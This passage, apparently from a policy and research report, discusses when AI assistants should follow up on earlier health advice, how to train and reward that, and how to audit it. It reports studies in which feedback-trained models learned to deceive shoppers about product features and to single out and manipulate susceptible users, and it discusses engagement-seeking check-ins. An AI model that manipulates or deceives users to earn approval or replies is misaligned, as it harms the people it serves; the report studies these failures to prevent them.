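These laws allow safety messages mainly because their restrictions are narrow, so a correction about ibuprofen doesn't need a special exemption. A check-in about a child's state of mind is a harder case. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot about self-harm one evening, and the next day the chatbot writes that it is there if they want to talk. That could be a responsible follow-up, but it also invites the child to return for emotional support. The message would be legally safer for the operator if it gave a crisis line number and encouraged the child to speak to a trusted adult.

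The California, New York and Washington laws do not prohibit even a message like "I miss you" when the user is an adult. General consumer law against deceptive practices might apply if a company lied about a danger to get people to open its app, but a vague question about someone's back would be very hard to challenge.

### Telling the two kinds of message apart

A safety message should name a risk, such as "You may be taking ibuprofen with warfarin," so that the user can check whether it is true. "Just checking in on your health journey" makes no claim that could be wrong, so an assistant can send it to anyone at any time. If the user's phone is locked, the assistant can wait to show the risk until the user unlocks it.

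Check-ins should also stop once the user has stopped taking the ibuprofen or the risk has passed for another reason. An assistant that offers to ask again in ten days should say that it won't ask after that. Check-ins meant to increase engagement have no natural end, because there is always another week in which the user could open the app.

The user should not have to reply in order to benefit. This is easy for a correction but harder for a check-in, which by definition asks a question. The assistant can get around the problem by including the answer to the dangerous case:

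> On May 3, I suggested ibuprofen for your back without asking about your other medicines. If you take a blood thinner such as warfarin, please stop the ibuprofen and speak to a pharmacist or doctor today. If you don't take one, you can ignore this message. I won't bring this up again.

Someone who takes warfarin can act on this message without opening the app. Without a reply, the assistant can't find out about things like an old stomach ulcer, but the company also gains nothing from sending the message to people who don't need it.

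The decision to send a message should not depend on how likely the user is to leave the product. The software that makes it should not receive the user's predicted chance of canceling or a list of people who have become less active. The assistant does have a good reason to consider whether the user will return before the risk window closes. If they probably will, it can wait and raise the matter in conversation. A user's absence can therefore affect how the assistant delivers a warning, but it can't be the reason for the warning. A message that goes only to people who have become less active is meant to bring them back. One test is whether the assistant would also warn somebody who opens the app ten times a day, as it would about the ibuprofen in their next chat.

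A company could imitate the first three features. It could name a trivial risk, promise to write only once and then find another trivial risk the following week. The user sees each message separately and can't see the rule that triggered it, so they can't check the fourth feature. The company chooses that rule and also what to reward when it trains the assistant. Rewarding messages that users like would not be enough, since people can also like being flattered or missed.

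## Training assistants to follow up

The usual way of training assistants does little to teach them to follow up well. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write similar replies. The rater usually judges one conversation as soon as it ends. In the back-pain case, the rater would see a question about a sore back and a reasonable suggestion to take ibuprofen, but not the packing list two weeks later or the bleeding after that.

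A rater who can't see the earlier chat might even mark down a good follow-up. If a user asks for a recipe, for example, a reply that also asks about blood thinners would look like a distraction. Training on rated replies also can't teach an assistant when to send an unprompted message, because there is no reply to rate when no conversation is open.

### What the written rules say

AI companies also train their models on written descriptions of how they should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. A sentence in the constitution about old advice could therefore change what Claude does even if no human rater ever saw such a case.

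Several passages in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) support correcting earlier advice. Claude should be "forthright", which means volunteering helpful information when it can reasonably conclude that the user would want it. Almost anyone taking ibuprofen with warfarin would want to know that the combination is risky. Claude should also be honest when people won't like what they hear, which presumably includes admitting that its own advice was wrong. A business that builds an app on Claude can limit what Claude discusses, but can't make it withhold information in ways that damage users' interests.

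The constitution is just as clear that Claude should not encourage excessive use or reliance when this isn't in a person's interest, and that it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Claude must never manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by creating false urgency. A model that followed these passages would not send most of the manipulative check-ins that critics worry about.

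However, the constitution's guidance on helpfulness does not mention returning to advice from an earlier conversation or messaging a user who hasn't started a new one. Its only remark about checking in is in a list of annoying habits, where Askell and colleagues include checking in more than necessary during simple tasks. They mean tasks that Claude is carrying out for someone, but a model could easily apply the lesson to old advice and avoid following up.

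Training an assistant on a rule such as "always follow up on advice about medicines" might not help. Askell and colleagues believe that narrow lessons can change a model's behavior broadly. For example, a model taught to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even if this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. A model trained to follow up on all advice about painkillers could learn the same thing, and its messages would start to read like legal disclaimers.

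OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and follow-up is currently one of those. The new version has a subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Follow-up needs memory for a different purpose, to check whether the assistant's earlier advice is still safe.

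The new Spec also includes an instruction for the model to make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). That could cover a dangerous mistake in last month's advice. But the instruction is in a section on human oversight, next to rules against evading monitoring and shutdown, so it is a weak basis for expecting a follow-up message about ibuprofen.

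In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model anything about hard cases. Examples of follow-up could easily have the same flaw. Any decent model will follow up if the user reports black stools, but it needs guidance for day five, when the user has said nothing about other medicines.

In the older version from October 2025, which has since been replaced, OpenAI (2025) required an assistant that acts on its own to stay within a scope agreed with the user, even when going outside it would seem to help them. Read strictly, this would forbid an unprompted correction to someone who had never agreed to receive messages. But the product's design could also set the scope. People who set up a dot know that it will write to them, so a correction would probably be within scope. For its other products, OpenAI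 could remove the doubt by asking users for permission.

That version also barred the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company intends to optimize for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section in October 2025 that discourages language likely to make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. In March 2026 it updated a model to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A notification that hints at a danger without naming it works in much the same way, so the update is a small sign that a company can train an assistant out of such habits.

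OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. It measures the gap with 596 prompts, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Each prompt is a short conversation, so a model could do very well on them without ever returning to old advice.

### Feedback after the consequences

*Hindsight training* deals with part of the problem by delaying the rating until the rater knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops the method for assistants that give advice. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. An assistant trained with ordinary feedback claims that two of them do. The customer is pleased at the end of the chat, when an ordinary rater would score it, but learns at home that the claim was false.

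Liang and colleagues define how well things go for the customer after the conversation as

*U* = Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> *r*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *r* is how good the situation *s* and the person's action *a* are for them at time *t*, and γ is a discount that makes later events count for less. The sum starts when the conversation ends and continues until the consequences have played out. At the end of the chat, a rater can only guess at *U*, and the guess depends on beliefs that the assistant has just influenced. Training on these guesses therefore rewards the assistant for raising people's hopes.

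Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate them:

1. The assistant advises a simulated customer, who can't see the products' features.
2. The customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. A second model, the *world model*, reveals what happened, such as whether the television has 8K.
4. A rater who knows the outcome compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
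5. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred interaction.

The world model can predict the consequences without input from the assistant's attempts to persuade, so the assistant gains nothing by being persuasive. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes errors, because those errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each. The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger Llama model simulated the customer, the rater and the world. The score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase didn't meet their requirement, and up to 1 if it did, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

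During training with ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose while the customers' true scores fell, eventually becoming negative in the shopping test. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and true scores. A model trained with hindsight on shopping alone also did better on a group of general tests for made-up claims, scoring 0.50, compared with 0.44 before this training and 0.43 after ordinary training.

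Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant once before and once after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
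| True score (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two assistants almost the same. A company that relied on those ratings would not know that one of its assistants was misleading most of its customers.

The experiment was much simpler than real advice. Participants picked questions from a short menu and read prewritten replies, and a purchase either met a single requirement or didn't. The models were also small and are now old. But the flaw the experiment exposed is in the timing of the feedback, and a more capable model would presumably exploit it better.

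### Adapting hindsight to old advice

To train follow-up this way, a developer would first write a user history that includes facts the assistant can't see. For instance, the user is still taking the ibuprofen and started warfarin on Tuesday. The assistant gets only what a real product would give it, such as the old chat and today's request for a packing list. It then decides what, if anything, to say. A simulated user reacts, the simulation runs forward a few months, and the rater sees the outcome.

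In the shopping study, people who didn't buy anything got no further information. The same design would be a serious flaw here, because missed cases occur when the assistant stays silent. The simulation has to continue after silence too, or the rater will never see the bleeding that a message would have prevented.

Raters can also misjudge rare harms. Suppose one in 100 people who keep taking both drugs has a serious bleed. If the rater sees one simulated ending for each choice, silence will look harmless 99 times out of 100, and the warning will look like a needless interruption. The developer should instead show the rater how often harm occurs over many simulations, or can take the risk from medical research instead of simulating it.

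An inaccurate simulation matters more here than it did in the shopping study. If Liang and colleagues are right, it wouldn't reward the assistant for deceiving people, but it would teach the assistant to speak too often or too rarely. If the simulation makes bleeding ten times as common as it is, the assistant will learn to send a one-minute message when the chance that the user is still at risk is one in 5,000, instead of waiting until it is one in 500. The simulated users also need to behave like real ones. If they read every word and always obey, a warning buried in the fourth paragraph will seem to work well.

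### Rewards over several conversations

The *reward*, the score that training tries to increase, also needs to cover more than one conversation. Xu and colleagues avoided this need by training their reminder system, ProMemAgent, on scenarios with known right answers. This is a sensible way to teach timing, but it doesn't show the model what its message achieved or which wording worked best.

A reward that runs over months can fail if it discounts later events too steeply. In Liang and colleagues' formula, the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later events. If γ were 0.9 per day, a harm 90 days away would count for less than one ten-thousandth of the same harm today. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide ended up in the hospital after about three months, so training with that discount would give an assistant almost no incentive to prevent such a harm. If γ were 0.999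 per day, the harm would keep about 91% of its weight.

It also matters which harms the reward counts. Suppose that careless first answers, with no follow-up, would lead to 100 injuries. Suppose careful first answers would prevent 80 of these, and follow-ups prevent 40% of whatever remains. A careless assistant's follow-ups then prevent 40 injuries, while a careful assistant's prevent only eight, because just 20 remain. If the developer rewards injuries prevented by follow-ups, the careless assistant scores five times as much, for preventing harm that its own first answers would have caused.

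The developer should instead penalize the injuries that still happen, no matter which conversation could have prevented them. The careful assistant would then lose 12 points and the careless one 60. This also answers the worry that an assistant that can correct itself later will be less careful with its first answer.

### What the examples must contain

The model first needs examples to imitate. The most useful ones come in sets that are nearly identical except for one detail, which changes what the assistant should do. If every history that mentions warfarin called for a warning, the model would learn to warn whenever the word appears. In each history below, the user mentions warfarin today.

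| What else the history contains | What the assistant should do | Mistake the example prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant suggested ibuprofen two weeks ago. | Correct the advice in the same reply. | Missing a live risk |
| The assistant suggested ibuprofen, but the warfarin is the user's father's. | Say nothing about the ibuprofen. | Mixing up two people |
| The user said last week that they had stopped the ibuprofen. | Say nothing about it. | Warning about a risk that has passed |
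| The assistant suggested only a heating pad. | Say nothing about it. | Treating any old advice as dangerous |
| The assistant suggested ibuprofen, and the user later asked it to stop asking about their back. | Warn once about the two drugs, and don't resume the check-ins. | Ignoring the request, or taking it too literally |
| The user has already heard this warning and asked not to discuss it again. | Respect the request. | Nagging |
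| The user had mentioned warfarin in the first chat, and the assistant suggested ibuprofen anyway. | Correct the advice and admit the mistake. | Presenting its own error as news |

The last kind needs the most care. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work too leniently when it appears as their earlier turn in a conversation, so some examples should present the bad advice as the assistant's own earlier turn and follow it with a frank correction. But if every return to old advice ends in an apology, the model will learn to back down whenever it revisits its advice. It also needs examples in which the advice was right, the user pushes back, and the assistant politely holds its position.

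The model should also practice on cases with no clear answer, since a rater can still judge which of two imperfect replies is better. Real chats would be the most realistic source, but they contain many medical details that people didn't share for this purpose. A developer should therefore write artificial histories where possible and otherwise ask permission to use real ones.

A model trained on equal numbers of histories that do and don't call for a follow-up would follow up far too often. Suppose half of the training histories call for one, but only one in 1,000 pieces of real advice does. The model may estimate from the evidence in a chat that there is a 90% chance of a live risk, or odds of nine to one. In real use, the same evidence gives odds of nine to 999, or about 0.9%. That still justifies a message that takes a minute of the user's time, but not one that is likely to make them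 turn notifications off. The developer can adjust the model's estimates for the true rate, or add many more histories that need no follow-up.

### How a reward for replies picks the wrong message

Even with good examples, the wrong reward, such as one based on reply rates, can undo the training. Suppose a company tests two messages on people who may be taking ibuprofen with warfarin. A self-contained warning prevents 40% of the harms that would otherwise occur and gets a reply from 10% of recipients. The question "How are you feeling?" prevents 15% and gets a reply from 45%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a complete warning needs no answer.

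The vague question gets more than four times as many replies as the warning, but the warning averts nearly three times as many harms, so which one scores higher depends on which of these the assistant is rewarded for.

A company might try to reward both. This sounds like a reasonable compromise, but replies come from everyone who gets the message, while harms threaten very few. If one recipient in 1,000 would otherwise be harmed, the results per 1,000 messages look like this:

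| | Harms averted | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained warning | 0.4 | 100 |
| "How are you feeling?" | 0.15 | 450 |

The question gets 350 more replies than the warning but prevents 0.25 fewer harms. Training would favor the warning only if the company valued one prevented harm at more than 1,400 replies. If one recipient in 100 were in danger, the threshold would be 140 replies. So a bonus for replies can determine which message the model learns to write, even if it seems tiny compared with the value of preventing an internal bleed.

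Replies are also much easier to observe than injuries. A test would need only a few dozen people to detect the difference in reply rates, but hundreds of thousands to detect the difference in injuries. If the reward includes both, the model will learn to get replies before it learns to prevent injuries. Counting only helpful replies, such as "I do take warfarin, thank you", would be an improvement, but it would still penalize a message so clear that the user stopped taking the tablets without replying.

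### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A reward based on users' reactions can also produce unintended behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

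For a company with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, yet the average conversation would look fine. An employee who read one random conversation from each of 100 users would have about a 13% chance of seeing none from the affected users. Williams and Carroll also caution that the obvious remedies, more safety training and a second model that filters out bad replies, may be less promising than they seem.

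These users were simulated and the models are old, so the result doesn't show how often today's assistants do this. But follow-up would give a model better opportunities to do it than Williams and Carroll's models had, because memory would help it recognize susceptible people and unprompted messages would let it choose when to approach them. A model rewarded for getting replies would score well by sending vague health warnings to a frightened person who answers every one.

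Later work by Liang and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond a few susceptible users. Their shoppers were ordinary, and feedback at the end of the chat was enough to teach the assistant to invent features. Milder versions of the problem persist in current products. On the day OpenAI published its new Model Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

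The safest course is to exclude users' reactions to follow-ups from the reward, except for complaints and requests to stop. Even complaints need some care, because a model penalized whenever someone is annoyed will learn to avoid telling people things they don't want to hear, such as that they should stop taking a painkiller that works.

### A fixed rule outside the model

A company could also leave the model as it is and restrict what it can send. Ordinary software, which the model can't alter, would check each message before it reached the user's phone. The software might allow one unprompted message per piece of risky advice, and only if the message names the advice and the danger. It would block anything on a subject the user has asked not to hear about.

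Such a rule has clear advantages over training. Anyone can read it and check that it works, and it stays the same when the company replaces the model. It is also more reliable. A trained model that agrees to stop asking about someone's back will probably remember, but a rule can keep the topic blocked. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, except where mistakes are severe or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Permission to send messages fits the second exception well, since the company itself will push to send more of them.

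The permission could follow OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which suggests recording an agent's scope in a form that software can enforce, including the tools it may use, a deadline and a maximum cost. Every scope must also include a timer that stops the agent when it runs out. In the back-pain case, the record might allow one notification about ibuprofen within the next three months and nothing after that.

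But such software can't determine whether the warfarin belongs to the user or their father, or whether a warning makes sense. If the rule requires a message to name a danger, a model trained to get replies will name one, however unlikely. A strict limit on notifications also blocks good messages. If the assistant uses its one notification to ask about blood thinners and the user starts warfarin a month later, the correction must wait until they open the app, unless the rule treats corrections separately.

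The two approaches work best on different parts of the decision. The model has to judge whether the old advice is now dangerous and explain why, because only the model can read the conversation. The software can set how many messages the model may send, through which channel and until when. The limit also affects training, because a model that practices with a single message and no guarantee of a reply has to put the whole warning in that message.

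The company must not reward the model for getting messages past the software, or the model will learn to describe every risk as severe. The company also must not loosen the limits when usage falls. Training the model can't prevent this, because the people who can change the limits benefit from more messages.

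## Auditing follow-ups

Users can't tell whether a company has loosened its limits on messages, because each user sees only their own. Even a company that keeps its limits may not know whether its follow-ups prevent any harm. An auditor has to look at many users, and at the risks the assistant said nothing about.

### What to log

Whenever the assistant rechecks a piece of risky advice, its software should record what it checked, what it decided and what happened afterward, if anyone finds out. For two users who asked about back pain, the entries might look like this:

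| What to log | A message sent | A decision not to send |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier advice | Ibuprofen for back pain, May 3 | Ibuprofen for back pain, May 3 |
| Stated risk | Serious bleeding | Serious bleeding |
| Trigger | The user mentioned warfarin on May 17 | Five days had passed |
| Decision | Correct the advice in the same reply | Stay silent, because the estimated chance of a live risk was 1 in 1,000 |
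| Message | The exact words | None |
| Outcome | The user said they would stop the ibuprofen | Unknown |

Each entry should also list the information used to make the decision. If that includes the user's predicted chance of canceling, the auditor has found a problem without reading any chats.

When companies audit follow-ups, they are most likely to leave out the decisions not to send one. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), on training proactive assistants, divides people's behavior into moments when the assistant could step in or stay silent, so researchers can grade silence as a choice. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that operate in physical surroundings, gives an example of how grading only the messages can mislead. A system speaks in two of ten sessions, and its replies score 2 and 3 out of 3. Its average is 2.5 even if all ten sessions called for help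 and it missed eight of them.

Missed cases are hard to find because they are rare. In the earlier example of a million pieces of advice, the less strict detector sent 58,500 messages and none about the other 941,500 pieces, which included 1,000 missed cases. An auditor who read 1,000 of those 941,500 pieces at random would expect to find about one missed case.

The auditor could find missed cases more efficiently by concentrating on silent cases that look suspicious, such as those in which the user asked about one medicine and later mentioned another. If 20,000 such cases contained 800 of the missed cases, a sample of 500 would turn up about 20. The auditor still has to sample the rest, because any danger nobody had thought of would be there. This takes a lot of reading. Even if a sample of 3,000 from the rest contained no missed cases, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that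 the rest contained fewer than about 900.

Another AI model could do the first reading. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of the silent cases, it would raise about nine false reports for every real missed case, so a pharmacist or other expert would have to check the cases it flagged.

When a user deletes a chat, the company should delete the matching log entries along with the advice record, and keep only a count of checks and messages.

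### Tests with simulated users

Developers can do some of this checking before release. They can write more user histories like those used in training and run them through the product with a simulated clock. The clock has to keep running while the user is away, because that is when the assistant would send notifications.

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published example, and it concerns mental health. The study built simulated users from chat histories that 22 people had donated, then ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each with an assistant that had memory. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through that involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety.

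The assistant often left out support that clinicians expected, which an auditor looking only for harmful statements would have missed. It gave explicitly unproductive advice in only about 2% of the sessions that the researchers graded. When the user never mentioned the crisis again, the assistant left out expected support in 59% of sessions involving suicidal thoughts and 83% of those involving anxiety. When the user did return to the crisis, the figures fell to 31% and 67%. Failing to follow up was one of the two most common omissions.

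All these simulations derive from just 22 people, and AI models did the grading. The users also opened every session, and the assistant's advice did not cause their crises. A test of follow-up would need the assistant to open some sessions and its advice to cause some of the crises.

The simulation also has to run long enough. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 days of conversations between AI companions and users aged 3 to 29. They tracked the share of simulations whose average safety score stayed at or above its first-day level. The share fell until about day 20 and then leveled off, so they concluded that short tests overestimate safety. The measure may explain part of the fall, since a simulation that starts with a perfect score can only stay level or get worse. The risk window should determine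 how long a follow-up test runs. A 20-day test would have ended more than two months before the man who took sodium bromide reached the hospital.

Developers also need a baseline. *Speak When You See It* (2026) studies assistants that guide people through tasks such as recipes. It compares them, at the same false-alarm rate, with a "blind" policy that decides when to speak without watching the video. A blind policy for follow-up might send a day-five message to a random share of people who asked about medicines. If the assistant sends as many false alarms as this policy and catches no more live risks, its memory and judgment aren't improving its follow-ups.

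Simulated users are less useful for predicting how real people will react. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulated users gave more positive feedback. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with those in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and real ones 45%, which makes them poor stand-ins for people who dismiss a notification.

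A developer also can't run a reliable trial by giving identical simulated users two versions of an assistant. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that these users can become different people depending on which version they talk to. For example, a user described only as a 30-year-old man might become a serious athlete if the assistant discusses exercise in technical terms. The researchers suggest asking simulated users about traits the assistant could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between the two versions, the comparison is suspect. Min and colleagues similarly consider simulation much better for auditing what an AI system would do than what a person would do.

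### Two evaluations of risks that build up

Two studies from 2026 tested risks that appear only when a model puts several pieces of information together, or when its memory fills up. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (November 2026), Peart, Hafner and Rocher examined distress that people reveal gradually. With three mental health support workers, they wrote an everyday conversation of 21 user messages on topics such as cooking and replying to a friend. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite, either all in the last message or one at a time across the conversation. A control version had none of these signs.

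The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models. An AI model graded each final reply on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had decided how strong the reply should be in each case. The models met their standard this often:

| Model | All five signs in the last message | Signs spread over the conversation |
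|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The grade also covered only the final reply, so a model got no credit for having recommended a doctor at the sixteenth message. Even so, the user's situation was the same in both versions, and four of the six models responded far more weakly when they had to infer it from scattered signs.

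Connecting poor sleep in one message with lost appetite in another is much like connecting ibuprofen with warfarin. But the tests all took place within single conversations, and the models had no memory feature. A developer could adapt the design by mentioning the two drugs in one message, in one long chat, or in two chats weeks apart. Peart and colleagues also recommend adding conversations with only mild remarks, such as a mention of one late night, to check that a more attentive model doesn't send unneeded safety messages.

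Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Remembering More, Risking More* whether an assistant becomes less safe as its memory fills with ordinary work. Counting mistakes over time can't settle this. When they ran an email assistant on an old mailbox from the energy company Enron, the assistant's violations increased as the company approached collapse in 2001. But violations also increased for an assistant without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive.

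To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers kept the test requests the same and varied only the memory. They loaded the assistant with its first few hundred interactions, froze its memory and gave it 40 requests, then repeated this with more and more interactions. They also ran each request without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the assistant had stored.

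The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on invented office work at a medical practice and a university. Violations caused by memory generally became more common as the memory grew. On the invented work, designs that search widely through old material led to violations in 30% to 50% of requests, while the rate for one that favors recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. For example, the assistants used one person's details in a reply to another, or relied on an address that someone had since corrected. Assistants can misuse records of their earlier advice in the same ways.

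The true rates were probably lower. An AI model graded the replies, and a person who checked its work found that only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory were real. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on how much is in memory and so can't explain the upward trend. But the grader wrongly flagged 112 replies with memory and only 35 without it, so its errors may well increase as memory grows.

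Another of their tests is more convincing because it needed no grader. They planted unique passwords in the files of agents that work on a user's computer, then searched the output for them. With empty memories, the agents exposed no passwords in 20 tasks. With a long record of routine work in memory, they exposed passwords in two to seven of the 20, depending on the model and platform, and never pointed out the problem.

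Neither evaluation measured whether an assistant follows up on its own advice, when it does so, or whether the follow-up helps anyone. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' design counts only the harm memory does. An auditor could adapt it to count cases where the assistant with memory gives a needed correction and the one without memory doesn't.

### Paired tests

A log can record what triggered a message, but the trigger may not be the reason the assistant sent it. A *paired test* can reveal the reason by running the same history twice with one detail changed. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used this method on mental health conversations. When the researchers rewrote a single user message to calm the conversation down, the chatbot's next reply became less concerning.

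One useful pair of test conversations varies the risk of bleeding. In one version the assistant suggested ibuprofen for the user's back, which carries that risk, and in the other it suggested a heating pad, which doesn't. If the assistant later asks "How's your back?" equally often in both, the risk of bleeding is not why it asks.

In another pair, the risk stays the same but one user is more likely to cancel their subscription. An auditor inside the company can directly edit the prediction of whether the user will cancel and see whether the assistant sends more messages. A third pair varies how lonely the user seems, with one mentioning dinner with friends and the other mentioning another dinner alone. Ibuprofen is equally dangerous for both users, so extra messages to the lonely one would suggest that the assistant is targeting people who tend to reply. The auditor should also compare the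 wording, in case the assistant writes to both equally often but more emotionally to one.

These tests should count remarks in chats as well as notifications, because someone who rarely opens the app may really need a notification. They should also avoid subjects such as suicide, where loneliness can be a good reason to get in touch.

Models give different answers from one run to the next, so a single pair is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs, and only the lonely user gets a message in 45 of them, while only the other user gets one in 15. If loneliness made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such audits.

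The auditor should write the user's messages in advance instead of having a model play the user. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) found that changing a simulated user's attitude to risk also changed which color of phone case they chose, often even when the researchers specified that the user had no color preference. A simulated lonely user might likewise complain more about their back, which would give the assistant a legitimate reason to follow up.

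### A trial with a holdout group

Paired tests can show why an assistant sends messages, but not whether the messages prevent harm. The best way to find out is a randomized trial, in which the company chooses a *holdout group* of users at random who don't get follow-ups and compares them with users who do. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

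where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates of harm without and with follow-up. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a fall in harm from 1% to 0.8%, a company would need about 35,000 users per group.

Serious harm is probably much rarer than that. The earlier rough calculation implied about 375 slow, serious harms per million people, and that follow-up would prevent half of them. Detecting that reduction would take about 126,000 users per group. With the more pessimistic guess of 7.5 harms per million, it would take more than six million per group. OpenAI has enough users for either trial, but a startup doesn't. A company could use fewer people by enrolling only those who got risky advice, since harm should be more common among them.

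The analysis must count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even people who turned notifications off. If the company dropped those people from the follow-up group, it would be comparing its most receptive users with everyone in the other group.

One objection to such a trial is that the company will never hear about many of the injuries. This matters less if both groups report them equally often. If half of all injuries went unreported, the trial would need about 70,000 users per group instead of 35,000, but the comparison would still be fair. The bigger risk is that follow-ups change what people report, because someone warned about bleeding is more likely to connect their symptoms with the ibuprofen. If follow-ups cut injuries from 1% to 0.8% but raised the share reported from 50% to 70%, the company would see reported injury rates of 0.5% in the holdout group and 0.56% in the follow-up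 group, and would wrongly conclude that its warnings cause harm.

The company should therefore look for injuries the same way in both groups, with a survey or, where users agree, through their medical records. But a survey that asks people in the holdout group whether they take ibuprofen with a blood thinner is itself a check-in, so detailed questions should wait until the risk window has closed.

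It may be easier to measure what people do. If one version of a warning gets 20% of recipients to stop taking ibuprofen with warfarin and another gets 40%, a trial could detect the difference with about 80 people per group. Measuring behavior works for drugs whose dangers research has already established, but not for career advice, where nobody knows which action would have turned out better.

The other objection is that withholding warnings is unethical. A company that knows a user takes ibuprofen with warfarin should tell them, whichever trial group they are in. So the trial should cover only messages whose value is in doubt. Min and colleagues note that checking in after a crisis could reduce the risk of a relapse or could be an unwanted reminder. A company could ethically compare day-five check-ins with no check-ins, or a notification with a remark in the next chat.

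It could also use a gradual launch. If OpenAI had picked the first users of dots at random, instead of starting with its more expensive plans, everyone still waiting would have formed a temporary holdout group. An independent committee should be able to stop any such trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. Under these limits, no trial would compare the most urgent corrections with sending nothing, but those corrections are sent because the danger is already well known.

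### Why opens, replies and visits mislead

If companies judge follow-ups by how many people open them, reply or come back to the app, a vague message will score better than a complete warning that needs no answer. This is a flaw in audits as well as in training. Companies will be tempted to use these measures anyway, because the product records them automatically.

More use of an assistant is not evidence that it benefits users. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported being lonelier and socializing less, although loneliness may have led them to use it more.

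These figures do have some uses. If users must open a correction to see its details and hardly anyone does, the correction can't be working. In a randomized trial, return visits can also expose engagement-seeking. If people who get follow-ups use the app more than the holdout group but are harmed just as much, the messages benefit the company and not the users.

Better measures include the share of ongoing risks that users heard about in time, the share of follow-up messages that were warranted, and how many people acted on those messages. An auditor should also find out which figures the company uses to judge the team responsible for follow-ups.

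### Who could audit, and what they need to see

Internal teams, regulators and independent researchers could each check different things, and few of them need to read people's chats.

| Auditor | Access needed | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The full log, the rules that trigger messages, and a way to replay old histories | Names and account details |
| Regulator | The rules and training rewards, every change to the message limits, trial results, and the power to inspect a sample of the log | Routine copies of chats |
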